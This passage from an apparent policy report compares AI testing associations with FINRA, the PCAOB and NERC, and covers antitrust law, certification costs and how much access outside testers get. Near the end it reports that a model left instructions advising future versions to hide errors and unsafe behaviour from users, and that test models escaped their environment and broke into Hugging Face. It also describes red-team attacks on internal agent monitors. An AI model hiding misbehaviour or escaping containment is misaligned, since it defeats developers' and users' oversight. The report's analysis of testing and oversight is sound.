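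One of Thomas's ideas would create the opposite career incentive. Developers' safety officers who sign off tests could be required to hold a licence from the association, which they would keep when they changed jobs. An officer who signed a false report would then risk a whole career.

Members' superior knowledge is their hardest advantage to remove. A FINRA examiner who doubts a broker's account of a trade can compare it with the records of a bank, an exchange or the customer. An AI examiner must rely mostly on the developer's records, and the developer's engineers know better than anyone where the model behaves oddly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside testers now get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Without a legal right of access, even an association with an independent board would see only what developers chose to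 show it.

### FINRA's record

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), a study of FINRA's industry by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. About a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

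FINRA had the information to anticipate much of this. In 2015 two of its own economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, used brokers' past records to predict who would harm customers, and the fifth they rated riskiest accounted for more than half of the harm. About 30% of brokers whom FINRA has sanctioned are still active within two years, and firms that hire them have a 25% higher rate of later misconduct than their peers, according to more recent research that The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* attributes to the firm Alpha Architect.

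The figures suggest that FINRA sparingly uses its power to remove people. They don't prove that the industry has captured FINRA, because some offences don't deserve a lifetime ban and nobody knows how the same brokers would have behaved under a different regulator.

Small brokerages complain that FINRA is harder on them than on large ones, which can afford to fight back. The Daily Upside also reports an analysis by the law firm CSG Law, which counted 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, but a 27% rise in actions against small firms, to 103. Small firms might have broken more rules. An AI association would have hardly any small members, so if it disciplined anyone, it would almost always be a large member.

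FINRA deserves credit for letting anyone look up a broker's history on its BrokerCheck website. Researchers could hardly have measured misconduct without those records. However, brokers can ask an arbitrator to delete a customer's complaint. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that most of these requests succeeded, and that brokers who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Arbitrators were evidently removing some of the best warnings. An AI association should decide in advance that developers cannot have bad test results erased.

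Approving an association's rules also doesn't show the SEC whether the association enforces them. Cato Institute (2026) recounts how Congress widened the SEC's power over self-regulators in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in their performance. The SEC can now rewrite FINRA's rules as well as approve them. But Nasdaq dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide for years after 1975, because NASD failed to enforce its rules. The supervising agency therefore also has to inspect the association's casework.

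Outside appeals correct only decisions that are too harsh. A firm that FINRA lets off has no reason to appeal, and its customers usually don't know there was a case. An AI association would have the same bias toward leniency unless a government agency could challenge passing results as well as hear complaints about failing ones.

Even the public majority on FINRA's board may not last. FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a November report from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site. If the report is right, the SEC's approval alone could undo a safeguard that followed from the Nasdaq scandal. An AI statute could prevent a similar change by requiring a public majority on the testing association's board.

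FINRA is also reconsidering how it investigates. In June 2026 it released an outside review with 24 recommendations, many of which address long-standing complaints from member firms, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. The recommendations include consulting a firm before demanding information from it and no longer investigating some violations more than five years old. Several are matters of ordinary fairness. For an AI association, though, the power to demand information quickly matters more than almost any other, and a developer could use up the 30 days before a release in consultations over the scope of each request.

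FINRA's defenders compare it with what government would do alone. Selig (2026), in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, argues that modern markets are too complex and fast-moving for agencies to oversee alone. He chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and was speaking to a friendly audience. The best evidence for his view comes from a critic, Edwards (2016), who writes in *Self-Regulation's Dark Side* that the SEC, which oversees investment advisers without a self-regulator, had the budget to review each one only once a decade. FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year, funded mostly by the industry. Frequent examinations may well protect people better than rare ones, even if the regulator conducting them is somewhat too lenient.

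That comparison also weakens the threat to replace FINRA. Representative Lisa McClain has introduced a bill to move FINRA's powers to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that the bill has seen little action, and that hundreds of employees left the SEC last year. One technology executive told the publication that brokers and advisers would welcome the change because the SEC has fewer rules. The threat of abolition can't pressure a regulator to serve the public if the industry would welcome abolition.

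### The end of self-regulation in accounting

In 2002, US accountants lost the power to police their own audits of public companies. Until then, their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards. Accounting firms reviewed one another's work every three years, and a Public Oversight Board of respected outsiders monitored the reviews.

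The outsiders on the Public Oversight Board depended on the accounting profession for money. In January 2000 an SEC-ordered investigation found more than 8,000 violations of independence rules at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, many of them by staff who held investments in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the board to examine other large firms. That May, a section of the accountants' institute told the board that it would not pay for the examinations. The board had eminent members and a clear task, but the firms it was meant to examine could withhold the money it needed to examine them.

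The reviews were lenient, perhaps because a firm that failed a competitor could expect that competitor to review it in turn. Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen's quality controls around the start of 2002, as the Enron scandal was destroying Andersen. The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the head of the SEC discussed a replacement with the large firms without consulting the board. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

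| | Before 2002 | Under the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing standards | The accountants' institute wrote them | The PCAOB writes them and the SEC approves them |
| Inspections | Another accounting firm, every three years | PCAOB staff, yearly for firms with more than 100 public clients and at least every three years for others |
| Money | Accounting firms' dues | Compulsory fees on public companies, and later also on brokers |
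| Overseers | Outsiders without power over their own budget | Five full-time members whom the SEC appoints, at most two of them accountants |
| Penalties | Expulsion from a professional body | Fines and bans on auditing public companies |

In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux tested whether inspection improves audits. The PCAOB also oversees foreign auditors of companies listed in the US, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned that a client might fail, and reported serious weaknesses in a client's controls, more often than auditors in countries that kept inspectors out. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways too, but this is better evidence than any for FINRA or INPO.

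The industry still had influence over staff after it was removed from the board. From 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of this information came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG then reworked some of the files, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million. The equivalent in AI testing would be a leak of secret test questions, which a developer could train its model on without leaving an obvious trace.

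Enforcement also stayed weak. According to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, PCAOB inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits by the four largest US firms by 2019, but those firms had faced only 18 enforcement cases. In 2023, inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits examined. Inspectors select audits partly for risk, so the average audit is probably better. The SEC chooses the board's members, so its politics also affect the board. The SEC replaced all five members at the end of 2017 and dismissed the new chair in 2021.

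### What the Constitution allows

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private association help to regulate only if the association works under a government agency's authority. The rule comes from Supreme Court decisions on two coal laws. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a later law, under which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission decided on them.

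Courts still disagree about how much authority the agency needs. A 2020 statute created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that regulates doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could reject the authority's rules only if they conflicted with the statute, and could not change them. Within weeks, Congress let the commission rewrite the rules. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended law. The Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking process in 2024 but rejected the enforcement provisions, because the authority could investigate and sanction people without the commission's approval. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their decisions in light of another ruling, which left the disagreement over enforcement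 unsettled.

An association may have to wait for government review before it can expel a member. In 2024, a court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA had accused Alpine of mistreating customers, partly by charging a $5,000 monthly account fee, and of ignoring an order to stop. Alpine would probably have gone out of business while it waited for the SEC. The court let FINRA's case continue and did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional.

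A short delay to one AI model does less damage than expulsion, so a court might let an association order the delay without a prior review, but the association could not count on that. A safer approach would be for the association to report the danger and a government official to issue the emergency order, as the FRONTIER Act has the Secretary of Commerce do.

The official could come from an agency other than the SEC, as in the regulation of the electricity grid. The 2005 statute that made the grid's standards mandatory lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify an "electric reliability organization" and approve its standards before they become binding. FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation in 2006. FERC can review the corporation's fines or penalise a power company itself. Under the statute, FERC must respect the corporation's technical judgment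 but not defer to it about a standard's effect on competition, a distinction that would suit AI well.

FERC can also order the corporation to propose a standard. After attackers with rifles disabled 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC gave the corporation 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and the corporation met the deadline. But as Thomas notes, FERC cannot impose consequences if such a proposal is inadequate, whereas the SEC can add to and delete from a self-regulator's rules. He would give an AI supervisor both powers, to request a rule by a deadline and to write its own if the proposal was inadequate. An AI law that copied only FERC's power to send standards back might be struck down under the Fifth Circuit's 2022 reasoning.

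Thomas would build the supervising agency from CAISI. He writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and he sees a private board as protection from political interference. But to satisfy the courts, the agency must be able to overrule the association, which gives whoever controls the agency much of the control that the private board was supposed to prevent.

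### Objections to an AI association

Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be a small part of AI regulation but not a substitute for the rest. Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, worries about a system that favours a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), the institute's president, takes a harder line in *Fear Itself* and wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

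In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that Meta's self-governance schemes, which began around 2018, seemed mainly intended to hold off government scrutiny. She adds that jury trials have since revealed that the company was concealing evidence of harm to children. Meta was policing only itself, so this precedent is closer to a developer's internal controls than to an association of rivals.

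Supporters reply that capture threatens every kind of regulator. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an association would replace this with a formal public process. An association would bring some of the bargaining into the open, but developers would still have good reason to lobby Congress and the supervising agency.

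Thomas replies more practically that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency industry funding, expert staff and fast procedures. In practice, he says, it does not let civil servants earn $1 million, and it sets up a self-regulatory organisation when it wants those features. The PCAOB weakens this argument because it shows that Congress can pay for expertise without giving members a share of control. Congress gave it compulsory fees and exempted it from civil service pay scales, and for years its chair earned more than $670,000, yet the firms it inspects have no seats on its board.

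Steele and Thomas disagree less about the need for a public agency than their labels suggest, since Thomas wants one that can enforce the rules directly. Both would object to the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to run without government oversight. The Los Angeles Times piece defends the idea of a consortium built by the companies, on the ground that government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. Yet its author also says that firms in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear harsher regulation by government. A consortium has less reason to be strict if companies no longer fear this.

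### Would other countries trust it?

Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded US body as the judge of international standards. Le360 (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has said a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone. Hassabis presents his association as a starting point for international standards.

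Kahn suggests that other countries might follow a strict US body anyway, just as many rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decisions about medicines. But the FDA is a government agency, and drug companies have no seats on it. Kahn also notes that market access gives no leverage over a model that a foreign government builds for its own military.

Even with a federal statute behind it, the PCAOB could not fully inspect accounting firms in China until 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. A foreign AI developer that doesn't need American customers would have less reason to comply, and handing over an unreleased model is a bigger concession than letting inspectors see an audit file.

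Electricity is a more hopeful case. Most Canadian provinces enforce the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standards, although a US agency oversees the corporation. Canadians sit on its board, and provincial authorities decide whether its standards apply in their provinces. The two countries also share a grid, so a failure on one side of the border can black out the other.

Thomas would not offer foreign developers anything similar. They would have to meet the association's rules to reach US customers but would have no vote, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances that sensitive tests require. In the long run he favours Google's proposal for reciprocity, in which each country tests its own developers' models and accepts the others' approvals. The British government, for example, would then rely on a verdict that American developers had paid for. It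 would be in a better position to do so if the UK AI Security Institute could repeat some of the association's tests.

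## Effects on competition between AI developers

The developers that would run an industry association also compete with the companies it would test. Certification could hurt smaller companies if they can't afford it, whoever runs it. If rivals run it together, they could also break antitrust law, which prohibits companies from agreeing to restrict competition. These are separate problems, because a certifier could charge low fees and still act as a cartel, or charge high fees legally.

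### Who can afford certification

Suppose certification costs every developer $20 million a year, an invented figure that covers the tester's fee, computing time and the staff who answer the tester's questions. That would be about 0.03% of revenue for a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, but 4% for one with $500 million, which might be most of its profit. The cost is largely fixed because testing whether a model can help make a bioweapon takes roughly the same work however many paying customers it has.

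*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), concluded that rigorous voluntary certification could promote competition around trustworthy AI. It also noted a concern that mandatory certification before release would favour established companies. Engine, a start-up advocacy group, had warned the agency of a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that keep challengers out.

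Exemptions and fee scales greatly change the burden. The table assumes four developers that each earn $65 billion and one that earns $500 million.

| Invented example | Flat cost for everyone | Flat cost, with an exemption below $1 billion in revenue | $100 million in total, shared in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer earning $65 billion | $20 million (0.03%) | $20 million (0.03%) | About $25 million (0.04%) |
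| Developer earning $500 million | $20 million (4%) | Nothing | About $0.2 million (0.04%) |

A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's threshold for needing a licensed lab would have earned over $5 billion in three years, and three years of certification would cost about 1.2% of that. Anthropic's framework could cover much smaller developers. One with only slightly more than $500 million in annual AI revenue would pay nearly 4% of that revenue for certification.

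An exemption also makes the fee jump at the threshold. In the example, a developer that grows past $1 billion owes $20 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $100 million in sales to cover the fee. A fee that starts near zero and rises with revenue would avoid this jump.

A more serious problem is that revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A start-up with hardly any customers could build a model that is very good at hacking. A revenue threshold would leave that model untested, while a capability threshold would require testing that the start-up couldn't afford. It seems better to base testing requirements on capability and use revenue to determine who pays.

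A single association could fairly easily charge developers with less revenue lower fees, since FINRA already sets its fees partly by revenue. Competing labs have no reason to charge a poorer client less for the same work, so they would need a pooled fund or a public subsidy. They may also duplicate each other's costs. If three labs each spent $30 million a year developing tests and six developers shared the total equally, each developer would pay $15 million, against $5 million if one association did the work once. Competition might bring the $30 million down, though, and a monopoly has less reason to economise. An association's members would also choose how to split its costs, and three giant companies might consider equal shares fair even if a small fourth company couldn't afford to join.

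The time certification takes matters as well as its cost. A large developer can keep selling its old model while it waits for a certificate, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. If the association is the only tester, whoever manages its queue can hurt a challenger by delaying its test, even without failing its model. Competing labs offer some protection, because a developer can go to another lab when one is busy.

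Exempt developers may still need a certificate if buyers insist on one. Certification in several countries could also multiply the cost. In November Australia announced plans to make frontier developers operating there allow independent evaluation of their models, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. The government had not yet set the thresholds. If five countries each required their own $20 million assessment, the total would be 20% of the small developer's revenue but only 0.15% of the large one's. Small developers therefore have the most to gain if governments accept one another's tests.

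### Open-weight models

Open-weight models help competition, because a customer who finds a closed model too expensive can download an open one and run it instead.

Certification is harder for developers of open models, even if it is free. After release, a closed developer can still add a filter or block a user. An open developer cannot do either to copies people have already downloaded, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. An honest tester therefore has to judge an open model almost as if it had no safeguards, and may fail it while passing a closed model with the same abilities. The stricter treatment reflects a real difference in danger, but it would also benefit closed developers, which is a good reason not to let them set the standard alone.

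Rules written for closed models could also require things that developers of open models cannot do. Hassabis wants developers to fix critical weaknesses found after release, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Developers of open models can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

For open models, nearly all the testing has to happen before release, and testers should try to retrain the model as a criminal would. They should also compare it with open models already available, because blocking a model that is no more dangerous than existing ones does little to reduce risk. A developer could offer a model as a closed service first, then publish the weights some months later if no serious problem appeared. The delay would hurt the developer much less than a ban would.

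Hassabis would put representatives of open-model developers on his association's board, according to Le360. They could object to a standard that no open model can meet, but one or two seats wouldn't be enough to block it.

### When competitors set a standard

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Standard-setting usually falls under the rule of reason, because a shared standard can help buyers compare products and trust an unfamiliar brand. But rivals can also use a standard to keep a better product off the market. Three Supreme Court cases show how this happens and what an AI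 association would have to do differently.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned Harold Silver's two Dallas securities firms, which relied on direct telephone lines to brokers in New York. Members of the exchange needed its approval for lines to outsiders, and it gave temporary approval in 1958. In February 1959, without warning Silver, the exchange ordered its members to disconnect his firms. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Silver asked why by phone, by letter and in person in New York, and heard each time that the exchange did not disclose its reasons. He said one of the firms soon stopped operating as a result.

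The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange. Federal law required the exchange to regulate its members but did not excuse it from antitrust law, and no agency could review its treatment of Silver. The exchange should have told him the charges and let him answer them. Similarly, an AI association would need to tell a developer what its model did wrong and listen to the reply. This is awkward when the tests are secret, but the association could show the questions to a neutral expert who doesn't work for any developer.

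In 1985 the Court ruled that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an exclusion illegal. It matters more whether the group controls something the excluded firm needs to compete, and a certificate that most large customers demand could well qualify.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won one of its customers in 1971 with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met its code. The chairman then drafted the reply, which in effect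 called such devices unsafe, and a member of the society's staff signed and sent it without checking. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The Court held the society liable whether or not it had approved the scheme or stood to gain from it, because the society's reputation gave the letter its influence. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a standards body could avoid liability by deliberately staying ignorant of what its officials were doing. The society's code was only advisory, but 46 states had adopted it.

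The case shows why people with a stake in the outcome should not take part in decisions about their rivals. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2011) uses it to argue for balanced committees whose members disclose their interests. An AI association that borrows developers' engineers, as Thomas suggests, should not let them decide whether a competitor's safeguard meets the standard. Even a three-member board could be less balanced than it looks, because Google owns a stake in Anthropic.

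*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head wanted the code to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies rigged the vote by recruiting 230 new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against the proposal. They spent more than $100,000 and won by 394 votes to 390.

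Allied Tube argued that it was in effect lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, and antitrust law generally protects lobbying. The Court rejected this argument because Allied Tube had taken part in a private decision that itself affected the market. A developer may therefore ask Congress for a strict testing law, even for selfish reasons, but it can't rely on the same protection if it rigs an association's tests. Allied Tube packed the vote without breaking its association's rules, so an AI testing association needs rules that prevent vote-packing. It should base its standards on expert judgment and cap each industry's votes, including the votes of members' employees, suppliers and investors.

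### What Congress protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects certain joint research and production ventures from antitrust claims. Courts must judge these ventures by the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on time, a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount.

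In 2004 Congress extended this protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal, and it must make decisions by consensus. The protection covers writing and interpreting a standard, and using it to judge whether products conform. An association that met these conditions could therefore both write tests and run them with the Act's protection.

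A single industry-wide association could still lose an antitrust lawsuit, and a court could order it to stop the challenged conduct. The 2004 extension of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects only the association itself, so its member developers could still owe triple damages. The extension does not cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets. The Act also does not protect a joint research venture for most agreements that restrict its members' other research, and an agreement to slow AI development would probably do that.

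An association of three developers would have trouble showing a balance of interests. It would also have trouble showing open consensus if its best tests were secret, quickly revised and written by staff. Admitting customers, smaller developers and outside scientists as voting members would help with balance, and the members could agree on the standard in public even if the test questions stayed secret.

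### Where the legal risk rises

The danger depends on what an AI association does:

| Activity | What could harm competition | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing ways to break a model's safeguards | Members also reveal prices, plans or release dates | Low |
| Writing a voluntary test standard in the open | Members choose requirements that suit their own models | Low to moderate |
| Deciding which models can reach customers | Members deny a rival something it needs to compete | High, unless a public agency reviews the decisions |
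| Coordinating a slowdown | Rivals agree to hold back their products | Highest |

Public supervision matters most when an association controls entry to the market. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, largely because the SEC had the power to review them. An AI association without a supervising agency, like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning, could not use that defence.

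An agreement between developers to slow down is legally risky because courts may treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal whatever the motive. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Holland & Knight says a court would take a very different view of developers that fund safety research together but set their own schedules. An agreement to stop training whenever a model reaches a certain hacking ability seems harder to defend. A court might accept it if an independent body applied a narrow safety rule, but not if the developers used the rule to protect their existing products.

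Licensed labs mostly avoid these problems because a public authority sets the standard and each developer deals with its own lab. Developers could bring the problems back by agreeing among themselves to accept certificates from only one lab.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow improvements to competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says the complaint cites public statements and press reports but no internal documents, and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are false. The plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement. Each developer may slow down on its own, and publicly praising a rival's proposal is weak evidence of a deal. The case still shows that companies can be sued for discussing a slowdown in public, let alone organising one through an association.

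### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane did not think OpenAI, Google and Anthropic needed one to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, which cites Bloomberg. The two positions are closer than they sound because Amodei also wants developers to coordinate their pace, while the companies' talks appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

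FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the harshest official response, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He called the regulations barriers to entry that would protect established firms. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic.

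The Justice Department sounded more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. A possible model is a 2014 statement by the two agencies, which said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing information about a new way around a model's safeguards is similar. The statement doesn't settle whether rivals may discuss release dates or training budgets, which are among the things they compete on.

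Private lawyers disagree about how much antitrust risk remains. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Holland & Knight gives more weight to the dangers of coordinated slowdowns and the gaps in existing protections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business group's survey of unnamed antitrust experts, found little support for an exemption but considerable support for guidance. One respondent thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns under current law. Another said industries had long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

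Antitrust guidance seems enough for an association that only writes and runs tests. The guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state officials, though courts might find it persuasive. An agreed slowdown in AI development calls for a statute or a direct government order, because an informal promise from the current FTC would be poor protection against a later lawsuit.

In September, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had a proposal to let AI developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawmakers had put it into the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Asianet Newsable. As described, the proposal would cover warnings between developers, but not a joint decision about whose model may go on sale.

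### The moat and the known process

Cohere's Aidan Gomez accused the dominant American developers in a blog post of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but a competitor's complaint can still be valid. Hydrolevel also competed with a company it accused, and in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld its antitrust claim against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which set the industry's standards.

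AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, argues similarly that if the White House accord becomes law, its signatories will already have the required controls, while open-weight and mid-sized developers will have to pay to build them. That would give the signatories an advantage, though a small one if the law exempted small developers or based its fees on revenue.

Ferguson's own remarks give a reason not to overstate how much testing costs protect established developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. He was more worried about chips, power and construction. A $20 million testing bill is small for a developer that spends billions of dollars on those.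 But if models become cheaper to build, testing will make up a larger share of the cost of entry, and a threshold that seems harmless today could keep out future challengers.

The best reply to the moat criticism is that newcomers may fare worse without a published test. Anthropic had the money and the Washington contacts to negotiate over the Commerce Department's sudden restrictions in June. A start-up might have run out of cash before it found the right official. A published test with a fixed price and a deadline would let a start-up plan and make it harder for a well-connected rival to get special treatment.

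A known certification process helps small developers when the alternative is many inconsistent testers. If every bank and hospital demanded its own safety assessment, a large developer could assign a team to handle the requests, but a small one might have to give up some customers. One certificate that all these customers accept would replace most of that work. It could also help a newcomer compete with a famous brand, since a buyer who has never heard of the developer may still trust the certificate.

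This argument supports a common standard more than a single association. Licensed labs could offer much the same benefit if buyers accepted every lab's certificate. An association's consistency would help newcomers only if it treated non-members the same as members. The association could make this easy to check by publishing how long members and non-members wait for a test, what each pays, and how often each passes.

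## What testers need before a certificate means anything

A bank may trust the certificate of a developer it has never heard of, but the certificate can't be more reliable than the tests behind it. A tester can miss a serious danger because it had too little access to the model, ran out of money or used a bad test. This can happen to a licensed lab or an industry association, though the two designs differ in how easily they give testers what they need.

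### What each level of access allows

Outside testers have mostly worked through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A tester using the public API sees what a paying customer sees. If the model gives the tester usable instructions for growing a pathogen, the danger is real. A refusal is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may still give those instructions to someone who words the request more cleverly.

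A version of the model with its safeguards removed lets a tester measure what the model can do, then attack the safeguards separately. Copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, can also show when an unwanted behaviour appeared. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who saw only the finished model might never have learned of this. OpenAI has previously given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model, as it reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

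Internal documents let a tester judge the developer's reasoning as well as its model. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal material, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. With this access, a reviewer can notice, for example, that a developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe how a developer intends its safeguards to work, and the safeguards may perform differently under stress.

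The deepest level is employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who usually work in the developer's offices and see what its own risk assessors see. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about and that nobody could have found by questioning a model through an API.

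| What the tester gets | What it can conclude | What it still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | What a customer could get the model to do in these tests | Dangerous abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Model without safeguards, or early checkpoints | Roughly how much dangerous ability the model has, and when it appeared | Careless use of the model inside the company |
| Internal documents and interviews | Whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims | Safeguards that work only on paper |
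| Employee-like access | Whether internal safeguards work and how staff respond to warnings | Problems in areas it had no time or permission to examine |

The case for the deepest level became much stronger in July 2026, when some models that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells embedded evaluation, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the incident does support it.

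### What followed the September pledges

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but the companies have since carried out that promise quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the team's six members got company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

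OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a pilot. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The two newer assessors are Transluce, a non-profit that will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

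The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI show how much the same promise can vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, by the chief executive's commitment | Four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four agreed questions about models subverting control |
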